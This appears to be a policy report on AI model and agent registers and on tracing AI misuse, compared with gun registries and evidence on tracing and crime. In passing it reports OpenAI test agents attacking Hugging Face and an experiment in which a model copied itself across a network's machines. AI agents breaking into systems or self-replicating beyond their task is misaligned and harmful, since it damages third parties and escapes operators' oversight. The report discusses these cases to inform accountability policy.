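China has required companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, since March 2022. The rule covers recommendation systems and similar algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A company must file details including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching the service. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI that could have these effects have also had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms.

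An app that uses another company's filed model goes through a simpler registration and must display the model's name and filing number. This helps with tracing because police who find a harmful app can see which model company might have logs.

The regulator had accepted filings for 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, but that number doesn't show how many companies failed to file. In a campaign that spring, the regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign targeted failure to file or register, among other violations, but the regulator didn't publish a separate number for it. Even so, unregistered products could easily have outnumbered registered ones.

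The maximum fine under the algorithm rules is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, which a large company would hardly notice. The regulator's power to suspend a service is probably a much stronger reason to file.

These filings name companies. To identify users, China relies on other laws that require many online services to verify users' real identities and keep network logs for at least six months. If Chinese police trace AI misuse more often than police elsewhere, these laws are probably a bigger reason than the filing system.

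New York's version covers far fewer companies. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The incident reports may help investigators more than the register does, because each describes a particular event at a known time. But they depend on the developer noticing the incident, and OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

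Some organisations don't register their systems even when they have little reason to hide them, and criminals have much stronger reasons to stay off a register. In February 2024 the British government announced that its departments would have to list their algorithmic tools on a public register, but by late November none had listed any, according to the Guardian.

### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia has gone further than most countries towards a register of agents. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). People, companies and other organisations could give an agent limited powers, such as viewing their data without changing it or preparing a payment up to a fixed amount. Without such limits, someone who wants an AI assistant to fill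 in a tax return may have to give it access to everything else.

Ilves (2026) wrote in *Built for Delegation* that Estonia planned only to extend its existing systems for identity and delegated authority to agents, not to make them legal persons. Bloomberg had reported the plan under a headline about giving bots legal rights, and Ilves replied that nearly all the coverage had missed the point. Estonia's approach should make tracing work better, because the code leads to a human being. If an agent were legally responsible for its own actions, a trace might end at software that has no money and can't be deterred by prison.

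The economy ministry then gave other bodies only 12 days to respond to the draft law, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language newspaper Деловые ведомости. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised the draft.

By late October the ministry had narrowed the plan so that companies would have to wait and each individual could register only one agent, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The agent's code would go into a shared register, where authorities could check whom the agent was acting for. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

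Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry approved it by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved it.

Cybernetica's Arne Ansper argued that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. Estonians use an ID card or a phone-based equivalent to prove who they are and sign documents, and an agent would need an equally strong way to do both. If its credentials were weaker and its owner had given it broad powers, a thief could attack the agent instead of the card.

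His objection matters for tracing as well as security, because the register would still link a hijacked agent to its innocent owner. A weak credential might therefore be worse than no credential, at least until the owner could show that someone else had taken control.

Estonia's cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act and still needs parliament's approval to become law.

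If the bill passes, a website could record an agent's code and the time of its visit, and the authorities could then look up the person behind it, which would answer the investigator's question. But registration would be voluntary, so a fraudster's agent could visit without a code. The bill would also limit each person to one registered agent, so someone who uses one agent for email and another for shopping would have to leave one unregistered. The limit does make the first version easier to test, which seems sensible given how little time the critics had.

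### Agent bills in the US Congress

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a register, but its main purpose is to promote competition. It would let people choose an agent to shop or manage accounts for them on large online platforms, and stop those platforms from excluding rivals' agents. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is before the Senate's commerce committee.

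The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to offer interfaces that AI agents can use. Companies, and people who run their own agents, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use these interfaces.

The FTC could let companies register by self-certifying. The FTC, or a certification body it recognises, would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The FTC could remove companies that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered companies. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so the fines could be very large.

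The draft bill would register the companies and people that provide AI agents, rather than the agents themselves, although Senator Warner's office (2026) announced it as "an FTC registry for trusted AI agents". An investigator might use the register to find a company with a million customers, but only the company's own records could show which customer had sent the agent.

The draft does require an agent to keep an up-to-date record of its actions and show it to the user on request, except for anything the user has told it to delete. This exception protects privacy, but it might also let someone who had used a registered agent for fraud tell it to delete the evidence. If providers had to keep a basic record of times and accounts, investigators would still have some evidence even if users could delete the content.

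Another provision would let an agent hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would then have the same duties as the first. If everyone followed this rule, an investigator could trace the handovers back to the person who started the task.

An operator might avoid the register. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. They also note that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, so a victim who learns who ran the agent might still have to argue about who owes the money.

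Warner cited the Hugging Face intrusion when he introduced the bill, but his register probably wouldn't have helped, because it covers agents that act for users on big consumer platforms. OpenAI's own test agents carried out the attack. There were about 700 of them, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Davis Wright Tremaine cites.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would direct NIST to write standards for finding and controlling agents on an organisation's network. Under these standards, each organisation would keep a continuous inventory of its agents and verify who built and operates each one, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Congressman Gottheimer's office, 2026).

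NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, as Sabin reported in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer says that the bill "puts a driver’s license on every AI agent operating in this country". The published descriptions of the bill don't include a national register, although his comparison suggests one. Each organisation would hold its own inventory, much as American gun dealers each keep their own records.

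An inventory could help if an organisation's own agent caused the harm. In the Hugging Face case, a good inventory with tamper-proof logs might have helped OpenAI connect its agents with the attack sooner. An inventory would have helped Hugging Face less, because it would not have listed OpenAI's agents.

An AI bill published by Senator Blackburn's office has a subtitle on registering foreign developers of AI systems, which includes a public registry. This resembles part of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill that would make foreign developers appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. Such an appointment would help an American victim sue a developer abroad, but it wouldn't identify a foreign user.

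The executive branch has concentrated on punishing misuse. Blycha and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. They note that prosecutors would have to establish who deployed the agent and which parts of the system that person was allowed to use. The order creates no record of either, and it bars the use of its section on new models to require licences for those models.

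### How the registers compare

The table summarises what each register records or would record. The answers in the last column assume that investigators have already identified the system, which is often the hardest part.

| Register | Item registered | Responsible party named | Who can search it | Penalty for not registering | Could it answer "who ran this system at this time?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
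| National model registers (proposed) | Large or highly capable models | Developer | Mainly government | Share of turnover, or a ban on using the model | No |
| EU high-risk database | Systems for listed uses | Provider, and public authorities that use the system | The public, except for some entries such as policing | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Sometimes the public authority, but not the person or time |
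| EU model notifications | The most capable general-purpose models | Developer | The Commission, which must publish a list | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No |
| China's filings | Certain algorithms and public generative AI services | Company offering the service | The public, for basic details | Up to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules, or suspension | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Developer | State officials | Civil penalties | No |
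| Estonia's agent codes (bill) | One agent per person | The person it acts for | Authorities | None, since registration is optional | Yes, if the agent gave its code and the website kept a log |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Providers of consumer agents | Company, or a person running their own agent | The FTC, with a way for others to verify registration | Loss of access to platforms, and possible fines | Only with the provider's own records |
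| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Agents on an organisation's network | Builder and operator | The organisation itself | None for most organisations | Often, for agents in the inventory |

Existing registers do worst on the last question. Those that do better on it rely on a log that someone else keeps.

### Tying a register to an agent's actions

Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would link each agent's identity to its conduct. Whoever created an agent would register it, name a legally responsible person or organisation, and set limits on what the agent may do. If the agent created other agents, each would get its own entry under the original agent's. When an agent dealt with another organisation, it would present a credential, and software on both sides would check the action against the recorded limits before allowing it, then record the result.

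A system like this could show who was responsible for an agent, what that person had allowed it to do and when it acted. It could also reduce a problem that Blycha and colleagues take from the legal scholar Noam Kolt. Under American law, a person's liability for an agent can depend on how much control they have over it, so operators might protect themselves by controlling their agents less. Limits recorded in advance would make it harder for an operator to deny responsibility afterwards, though Blycha and colleagues accept that a court wouldn't have to treat the operator's own document as conclusive on what harm was foreseeable.

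Honest operators would still need a reason to go to this trouble. The paper describes a scheme by another legal scholar, Kevin Werbach, in which operators who register their agents get some legal protection. At the highest level of registration they would also post a bond, which could provide money for victims. Legal protection seems a good way to attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but it is of no use to a scammer who expects never to be identified.

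Blycha and colleagues overstate their case in arguing that the reduction in harm would be proportional to the share of agents registered. That would be true only if registered and unregistered agents were equally harmful. Suppose fraudsters run 20 of 1,000 agents, and the register lists 900 agents, including two of the fraudsters'. The register would then cover 90% of all agents but only 10% of those run by fraudsters.

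Organisations could improve on this by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, as the paper recommends. The rule would work best where agents already have to identify themselves, such as on a bank's dedicated interface for software. It would be much less effective on an ordinary website and would give almost no protection to a person who receives a scam message.

An agent might also spread without anybody registering the copies. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an open-weight model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result doesn't show that the model could do this on a well-defended network. The proposed system would reject such copies wherever they had to show a credential, but it wouldn't stop them from taking over poorly protected machines.

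## Who may search the records

ATF has 25 data systems that deal with firearms, and 16 of them contain information about people who bought guns from dealers, according to *Firearms Data* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Yet ATF can't search by name for the guns that most owners have. Congress has worked since 1978 to prevent such searches, because many owners fear that officials would use a list of their guns to take them. Records of AI use raise similar fears, and a log of someone's conversations reveals much more than a record of a gun purchase.

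### How Congress limited gun records

In March 1978, ATF proposed that dealers send it quarterly reports of most of their sales. The reports would not have included buyers' names and addresses, as GAO notes, but opponents saw them as the start of a national registry. Congress responded that year by forbidding ATF to spend money on consolidating or centralising dealers' records. It renewed the ban every year, extended it in 1993 to cover parts of records, and made it permanent in the 2012 budget.

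The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 went further by barring new regulations that would make dealers transfer their records to a government facility or that would create "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions", as quoted in a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to GAO. But the act also confirmed that dealers must give ATF their records when they close, which guaranteed that ATF would build up a huge archive.

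In 1996 Congress barred ATF from searching this archive electronically by name, so ATF keeps the records as images with no searchable text. If a closing dealer sends a searchable file, ATF converts it into an unsearchable format. Staff use an index to find the right dealer or gun and then look through the pages themselves. The archive grew from 297 million images in May 2016 to about 1.3 billion in June 2025. Edwards (2026) puts it at 1.4 billion in *ATF Contends 1.4 Billion Firearm Records Do Not Constitute a Gun Registry*.

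The Tiahrt amendments restrict how ATF can use and share trace data. According to Legis1, a site that follows Congress, they also require officials to destroy background-check records within 24 hours and prevent ATF from making dealers check their stock. Because of the 24-hour rule, investigators can't use an old background check to find a buyer when the dealer's own record is missing. Without a stock check, a dealer may not notice that a gun was stolen until police ask about it.

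### What the auditors found

GAO examined four of the 16 systems in detail. Two of them, including the archive of closed dealers' records, fully complied with the ban on centralising records. The other two had broken it at times. ATF had kept electronic records from some closed companies on its own server, and a regional programme had collected data improperly from 2007 to 2009. ATF cancelled the programme in 2009 but didn't delete the data until March 2016, during the audit.

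The system for multiple handgun sales complied with the spending ban but still contained more than 10,000 names that ATF should have deleted after two years. Even after ATF deleted a name, the tracing centre kept an image of the original report, including the name, and an agent could ask for it. A legal order to preserve evidence later stopped ATF from deleting names until September 2019. By January 2020 ATF had carried out all of GAO's recommendations.

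Grassley, who had requested the audit with another member of Congress, emphasised the violations. The audit gives people a good reason to doubt promises to delete records, though nothing in GAO's findings suggests that ATF was secretly listing every gun owner.

ATF has also had trouble protecting trace data. A House subcommittee held a hearing about this on 14 May 2026, according to NRA-ILA's *New ATF Director Tells Congress Agency Committed to Rebuilding Trust* (2026). The House Oversight Committee's *Higgins Opens Hearing on Privacy Protections and the Second Amendment* quotes the subcommittee's chairman criticising ATF's "improper treatment" of the data. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, blamed software problems and employee errors for past leaks.

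### Whether to destroy old records

In May 2026, ATF proposed letting dealers destroy their sales records after 20 or 30 years. ATF would also destroy the records of closed dealers 20 or 30 years after receiving them. It asked the public which period to choose.

ATF argues that old records are becoming less useful, since about 89% of successful traces in fiscal 2024 used records less than 20 years old. It also wants to cut dealers' storage costs and reassure people who worry about a registry.

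Opponents point out that the other 11% was 49,920 traces. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) objects that ATF never estimated dealers' savings, and that no later government could recreate destroyed records. The savings are probably small, because only 17% of dealers in the data ATF used had held a licence for 20 years, so most have no records old enough to destroy.

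ATF's percentages make the old records look less important than they are. The number of traces using records more than 20 years old fell by only 9% between 2015 and 2024, from 55,036 to 49,920. Their share of all traces fell much faster because police traced far more recently sold guns. Over the same period, traces using records more than 30 years old rose from 23,135 to 29,377.

Keeping records for 30 years instead of 20 would have preserved about 20,500 of the 2024 traces. ATF's explanation puts the figure at "almost 10,000", which seems to cover only the last five of the ten extra years.

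*ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026) gives the opponents' usual figure of roughly 50,000 traces a year, but this probably overstates the immediate loss. About 48,000 of the 2024 traces that used old records relied on ATF's archive, where the retention period would start only when ATF received the records. If a dealer sold a gun in 1990 and closed in 2010, ATF would keep the record until 2030 even under the 20-year option. The loss would grow over time because dealers could destroy their oldest records before closing.

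Everytown suggests that the true figure is more than 67,000 a year. It took the share of successfully traced guns that had been sold more than 20 years earlier and applied it to all trace requests, including those that failed. Applying that share only to the guns traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2023 gives about 43,000 a year.

The rule for dealers matters much less than the rule for the archive. In fiscal 2021, when dealers could still discard records after 20 years, only 1,349 of about 528,000 traces failed because a dealer had discarded the records. Many dealers may have kept their old records anyway. ATF could restore the 20-year limit for dealers and keep its own archive with little harm to tracing, but this wouldn't satisfy gun-rights groups, who mainly object to the archive.

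ATF has already given up one source of newer records, the reports that some dealers had to file on the used guns they took in. Everytown cites an internal email from May 2025 that suspended the reporting programme indefinitely.

### Whether an archive can become a registry

Erich Pratt of Gun Owners of America wants ATF to keep records from gun dealers that have closed for "ZERO years". He argues in *Written Testimony* (2026) that any archive of buyers can become a list for confiscation. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in the 1960s and, he says, promised never to use the list to take guns from honest owners. In 1991 the city banned many of those guns, and the next year police raided the home of a man who had refused to comply.

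New York is a reasonable example because it shows that a promise by one set of officials may not bind their successors. Pratt also lists countries where gun registration came before genocide, but that is much weaker evidence, since many countries have registered guns without a genocide following.

Representative Michael Cloud (2026) and other members of Congress have called ATF's archive an "illegal, digital, searchable gun registry". ATF denies that it is a registry, and GAO found that it complied with the law. The archive would make a poor confiscation list because it omits the records of dealers still in business and most private resales. But software can now read text from images cheaply, so the main obstacle to searching the archive by name is the law, which Congress could change.

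Three House Democrats, Lee, Frost and Mfume (2026), complained that ATF's proposal appeared to follow lobbying by Pratt's group. The argument continued at another House hearing on 18 November. In the title of its summary, reproduced by Targeted News Service, the committee insisted that ATF's record-keeping must not violate Second Amendment rights.

### The register of silencers and short-barrelled guns

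The National Firearms Act created a central registry, and the government has now stopped enforcing much of it. The act requires makers, manufacturers and importers to register each weapon, according to the Federal Register (2026). Congress based this system on its power to tax. A 2025 law cut the $200 tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and some other weapons, but kept it for machine guns.

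In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, James Hendrix, ruled in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* that Congress had no power to require registration of the untaxed weapons. His order covered only the people and groups in the case. The Justice Department didn't appeal, and on 9 October it stopped enforcing the requirement against anyone, as Durkin Richer (2026) reported in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*. Cekada told her that a nationwide policy would avoid a confusing patchwork of rules.

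ATF still accepts registrations "on a voluntary basis" (Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*). Congress hasn't repealed the National Firearms Act, so owners face an awkward choice about whether to register. Cekada said unregistered items still technically violate the law and that a later administration could reverse the policy (Fedeli, 2026, *ATF Director Courts the Firearms Industry in Series of Interviews*).

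The register will now become steadily less complete, and investigators will have less reason to find a missing entry suspicious. An AI register could lose its value in the same way if it depended on a narrow legal power that a court or a later Congress took away.

### Haynes and the duty to register

A registration law can also force people to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), prosecutors charged a man with possessing an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun. At the time, the duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained such weapons without following the rest of the National Firearms Act, so registering amounted to confessing. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination gave him a complete defence.

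The government can still punish a felon for having a gun, so it goes too far to conclude from *Haynes* that only law-abiding owners have to register guns. Congress also rewrote the act within the year. The new version required the maker or seller to register the weapon before handing it over, and barred prosecutors from using the information to prosecute the person who supplied it for earlier offences. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

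A law that made people register agents they intended to use for fraud would clearly conflict with *Haynes*. A law that covered every agent would be easier to defend, because most operators would not reveal a crime by registering. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop and identify themselves after an accident, partly because it applied to drivers in general.

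Lawmakers could avoid most of the difficulty by requiring AI providers to keep the records, because companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. This would work for hosted models, but someone who ran a criminal agent on a private machine could still have a defence against a charge of failing to register it.

### When lists of gun owners got out

In December 2012, the Journal News, a newspaper in the suburbs of New York City, published an online map of the names and addresses of handgun permit holders in two counties, which it had obtained legally through a public-records request. One county's sheriff said that jail inmates were taunting guards with their home addresses. Burglars later broke into a house on the map and targeted the gun safe, though nobody established that they had used the map. The state changed the law in January 2013 to let permit holders keep their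 details private, and the newspaper took the map down.

In 2022, California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed the personal data of roughly 192,000 people who had applied to carry concealed guns, including their home addresses and birth dates. Visitors could download the data from the department's new website of gun statistics. The department took the site down within a day, but an outside investigation found that people had already downloaded the files about 2,700 times.

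Both cases involved lists of permit holders, not tracing records. A list of names and addresses is far easier to misuse than ATF's archive of a billion pictures of sales forms. Being slow to search gives the archive some protection, but a thief who stole the images could use the text-reading software that ATF avoids.

### What a chat log reveals

People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages, debts, politics and legal problems, so a year of someone's prompts could reveal more about them than their email.

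Companies have already exposed such records. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories. Documents collected for identity checks can leak too. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had supplied for age checks.

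The fear of confiscation applies less to AI systems. A government could use a register to pressure the publishers of a model it disliked, but it couldn't recall the copies. Accounts are easier to control, because officials could order a provider to close them. The greater danger is probably that officials would search conversations for critics, or for people seeking help with something that had recently become illegal.

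### Legal demands for chat records

Police have already tried to identify a suspect from his prompts to an AI system. Forbes reported in October 2025 that American agents investigating child abuse had obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records about an unidentified suspect. He had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and the agents asked OpenAI for details of the user who had entered them. They eventually identified a suspect from other things he had told the undercover agent.

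People who ask an AI model for legal help have less protection than those who ask a lawyer. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose users' data to the authorities.

Lawsuits unrelated to crime can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order lasted until September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Removing names helps, but people often describe their jobs and families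 in enough detail for someone to recognise them.

Providers' retention policies also affect what police can find. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for up to five years if the user allows model training on them, and normally for 30 days otherwise. It can keep chats that break its rules for up to two years. Keeping suspicious chats longer seems a sensible compromise, but it helps only if the company notices the misuse before it would otherwise delete them.

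A provider may also find something worrying and decide not to report it. OpenAI's systems flagged violent content in the account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company closed the account but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. A lower threshold might have led to a warning, but police would also have received the conversations of many people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

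### Anonymous speech and published code

American law protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. An AI provider that gave every customer a different watermark could identify a fraudster from a letter, but it could also identify an employee who used AI to write an anonymous complaint about an employer.

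Courts allow some identity checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography websites to verify visitors' ages, even though the law burdens adults. The law was meant to protect children, so the case doesn't settle whether a government could require identification from everyone who uses AI to write.

Requiring registration of published models also raises a free speech question. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't make a mathematician get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. Model weights are less clearly protected, because people mostly run them and seldom read them to learn the developer's ideas.

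A duty to notify a register is easier to defend than a licence, because officials can't refuse permission. But if publishers had to give their real names, it would still end anonymous publication. The register could instead show a pseudonym and keep the real name sealed until a court ordered its release. This would make misuse only slightly harder to trace, because a model's publisher is seldom the person who misused it.

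### What limits on searching cost

A register can limit what officials may search. Gun laws already do this in several ways, and each kind of limit would make some cases of AI misuse harder to trace.

| Limit | What it helps prevent | Cost in traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate companies hold the records | One search that covers everybody | Investigators must find the right company or ask them all |
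| Queries about one incident | Browsing for people of interest | Officials can't look for similar cases |
| Warrants | Disclosure on a mere suspicion | Delay, and no name when evidence is thin |
| Audit trails | Secret searches by insiders | Almost none |
| Fixed deletion dates | Leaks and new uses years later | No trace if somebody discovers the misuse too late |

Dividing records among companies protects gun owners better than it would protect AI users. The United States had 128,960 active gun licensees in fiscal 2024, while a few AI providers hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. A company can also search its own logs by name or subject, which ATF can't do with its archive.

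Limiting each query to one incident would help more. The closest AI equivalent to ATF's serial-number searches is a search for an exact canary string, since semantic canaries can match many innocent people. The provider could first report only the number of matches, then release a name once investigators had a warrant.

Evidence needn't be lost while investigators wait for a warrant. US law already lets them tell a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and to renew the request once, while they seek a court order. If the same power clearly covered AI logs, a warrant requirement would interfere much less with tracing misuse. The power would help less when the provider was abroad.

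Audit trails are the cheapest protection, but somebody independent has to read them. GAO found that a technical defect let ATF agents see buyers' details they weren't supposed to see. A log of their searches could have revealed who took advantage of the defect, though it wouldn't have fixed it.

The cost of a deletion date depends on how long it takes investigators to ask for the records. If the delays follow a simple exponential pattern with an average of m days, and providers keep logs for T days, the share of cases in which the log still exists is:

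share = 1 − e^(−T/m)

Suppose the average delay is 60 days. Logs kept for 30 days would still exist in 39% of cases, and logs kept for 180 days in 95%. Keeping logs for five years would add the remaining 5%, but would expose about ten times as much conversation to leaks and legal demands as keeping them for six months. On these invented figures, six months is a much better choice than 30 days or five years.

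If providers kept basic records of accounts and times after deleting the conversations, an investigator might still get a short list of accounts, but could no longer search the conversations for a canary to find the right one.

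## Effects of tracing and registration on crime, and what to expect for AI

Keeping records about people takes away some of their privacy, so governments need some idea of the benefits. Records could help police solve cases, or discourage people who expect to be caught. They could also make sellers more careful, if police can trace bad sales back to them. For guns, the evidence is strongest for the effect on sellers, although political arguments about registration mostly concern owners.

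### Do traces help police make arrests?

ATF handles more than 600,000 trace requests a year and describes the results as crucial to solving violent gun crimes, but it gives no figure for the arrests they produce, and nobody else seems to have one. The Joyce Foundation's *Report Findings* (2024) notes that researchers have formally evaluated only one of ATF's tools for investigating gun crime, the NIBIN network that matches cartridge cases, and recommends that the Justice Department fund a national evaluation of tracing.

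The closest evidence comes from crime gun intelligence centres, where local police work with ATF and prosecutors. Staff try to enter cartridge cases into the NIBIN ballistics database and request traces within a day or two, and one team then investigates all the crimes linked to the same gun. Any benefit from tracing is therefore hard to separate from the benefits of ballistic matching and closer teamwork.

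Phoenix opened a crime gun intelligence centre in October 2017. Flippin, Katz and King evaluated it in *Examining the Impact of a Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (2021), when only three evaluations of such centres existed, none peer-reviewed. Two years after the opening, cases connected with NIBIN were 75.7% more likely to lead to an arrest than unconnected cases from the year before, according to CrimeSolutions' *Phoenix (Arizona) Police Department Crime Gun Intelligence Center*. The likelihood of charges or a conviction did not differ significantly.

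The increase in arrests is hard to interpret. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department site that rates such programmes, describes the connected cases as ones in which a NIBIN lead aided an arrest. If the researchers chose them that way, a high arrest rate was almost guaranteed. They also didn't check whether the two groups of cases were similar to begin with. *Evaluation of Phoenix Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (Katz et al., 2021) explains that they couldn't assign cases at random because the centre served the whole city. The centre also had eight weapons investigators and six digital forensics detectives, and the extra staff might have solved more cases even without the ballistic evidence.

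Figures from Milwaukee suggest that following up a lead matters at least as much as having one. The Joyce Foundation reports that police there cleared 36% of non-fatal shootings with a NIBIN lead in 2017, compared with 24% of those without one. But in 2014, they had cleared only 23% of the shootings with a lead. The leads apparently did little good until the police were organised to follow them up.

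The National Policing Institute's *MPD CGIC Evaluation 2019 Final Report* (2019) also examined whether Milwaukee's centre reduced gun crime. It found tentative signs that arrests based on NIBIN had reduced shootings, but the programme covered the whole city, which left no area for comparison, and gun violence was rising generally when the programme began. In Washington, DC, police tried an improved centre in the district with the most gun crime. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Evaluation of Crime Gun Intelligence Center Improvements Implemented in Washington* (2019) found no effect on violent crime over about 18 months, though the evidence seemed to help detectives.

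Detectives' time may be the main constraint. Police typically solve far fewer non-fatal shootings than fatal ones, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Unsolved Shootings* (2026) examines why. Research in Boston, described in a Manhattan Institute review, found that the two kinds of case were very similar, and that clearance rates differed mainly because detectives kept working on homicides after the first two days. A routine gun trace takes about 16 days on average, according to the Joyce Foundation, so the buyer's name may well arrive after the detectives on a non-fatal shooting have moved on.

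Police who investigate AI misuse could have the same problem. A provider might find the right account within an hour, but police still have to get a warrant, interview the account holder and work out whether a thief was using the account. If a fraud squad already has more names than it can investigate, better tracing will mostly add to the backlog.

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada provides the best-known evidence on whether registration deters gun crime. A 1995 law, C-68, required gun owners to get a licence by 2001 and register their rifles and shotguns by 2003. Handguns had been on a register since the 1930s. In 2012 Parliament abolished registration for most rifles and shotguns but kept the licence requirement.

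The programme became notorious for its cost. In 1995 the government expected to spend about C$119 million and recover all but C$2 million from fees. The Auditor General reported in 2002 that the cost would exceed C$1 billion by 2005, although that included licensing. Most of the money was spent setting up the system. By the end, the long-gun register cost only a few million dollars a year to run, so abolishing it saved little compared with what Canada had already spent.

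A witness who supported repealing Canada's firearms register told a Canadian House of Commons committee that police had failed to show its value and that its data were so poor they should be destroyed. Canada's police chiefs wanted to keep the register. Police computers queried the national firearms database thousands of times a day, but many queries ran automatically whenever an officer looked up a name or address, so the total is weak evidence of how often the register helped.

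*L'effet de la Loi C-68 sur les homicides au Québec* (Linteau and Blais, 2012), which covers Quebec from 1974 to 2006, is probably the most favourable study of the register's effect on homicide. Results in this field often depend on which other factors researchers adjust for, such as unemployment or the number of young men, so Linteau and Blais ran their analysis 93 times with different combinations. The trend in killings with rifles and shotguns turned downwards after the law in every version, and the change was at least marginally significant in 48. The study found no sign that killers had switched to other methods.

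This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all 93 versions use the same 33 years of data, so anything else that reduced these killings after 1998 could affect every version. The data also end only about four years after registration became compulsory in Quebec. Linteau and Blais acknowledge that they can't separate the register's effect from that of licensing.

They also describe an earlier study of several provinces, *L'effet des lois en matiere de controle des armes a feu* (Blais, Gagne and Linteau, 2011), which credited C-68 and a 1977 law with reducing gun homicides by 5–10%. The emergency physician Caillin Langmann has repeatedly found no such effect. His *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (2020) compared gun deaths with deaths by other methods between 1981 and 2016, which helps to rule out causes that would reduce every kind of killing, such as an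 ageing population. It found no benefit for homicide.

Langmann (2025) argues in *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* that the better-designed Canadian studies generally find no reduction in gun homicides. He objects that the 2011 study had too few years of data from before and after the laws. That objection seems fair, but three of the twelve homicide studies in his review are his own.

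The repeal is a better test of registration than the original law because Canada removed registration but kept licensing. Viau-Deschênes (2018), in *Effet de l'assouplissement du contrôle des armes à feu sur les homicides*, found that killings with long guns did not change in Quebec, Ontario or Alberta after the repeal. Using data up to 2016, she also found no effect of the original law on these killings, even in Quebec. Her supervisor, Étienne Blais, had co-written both of the favourable studies.

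Her study could easily have missed a real effect, though. The margin of error for the repeal's immediate effect in Ontario, calculated from her figures, was about 0.1 killings per 100,000 people, or roughly 14 killings a year in either direction. She had only four full years of data after the repeal, and a court case kept registration in place in Quebec until 2015. The Canadian evidence as a whole suggests that the register had either no effect on homicide or one too small for these methods to detect reliably.

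### Separating registration from licensing

American researchers have had even more trouble isolating the effect of registration. In *Relationship between licensing, registration, and other gun sales laws* (2001), Webster, Vernick and Hepburn used gun traces from 25 cities to work out how many crime guns came from dealers in the same state.

| State's laws | Cities | Average share of crime guns first sold in the state |
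|---|---|---|
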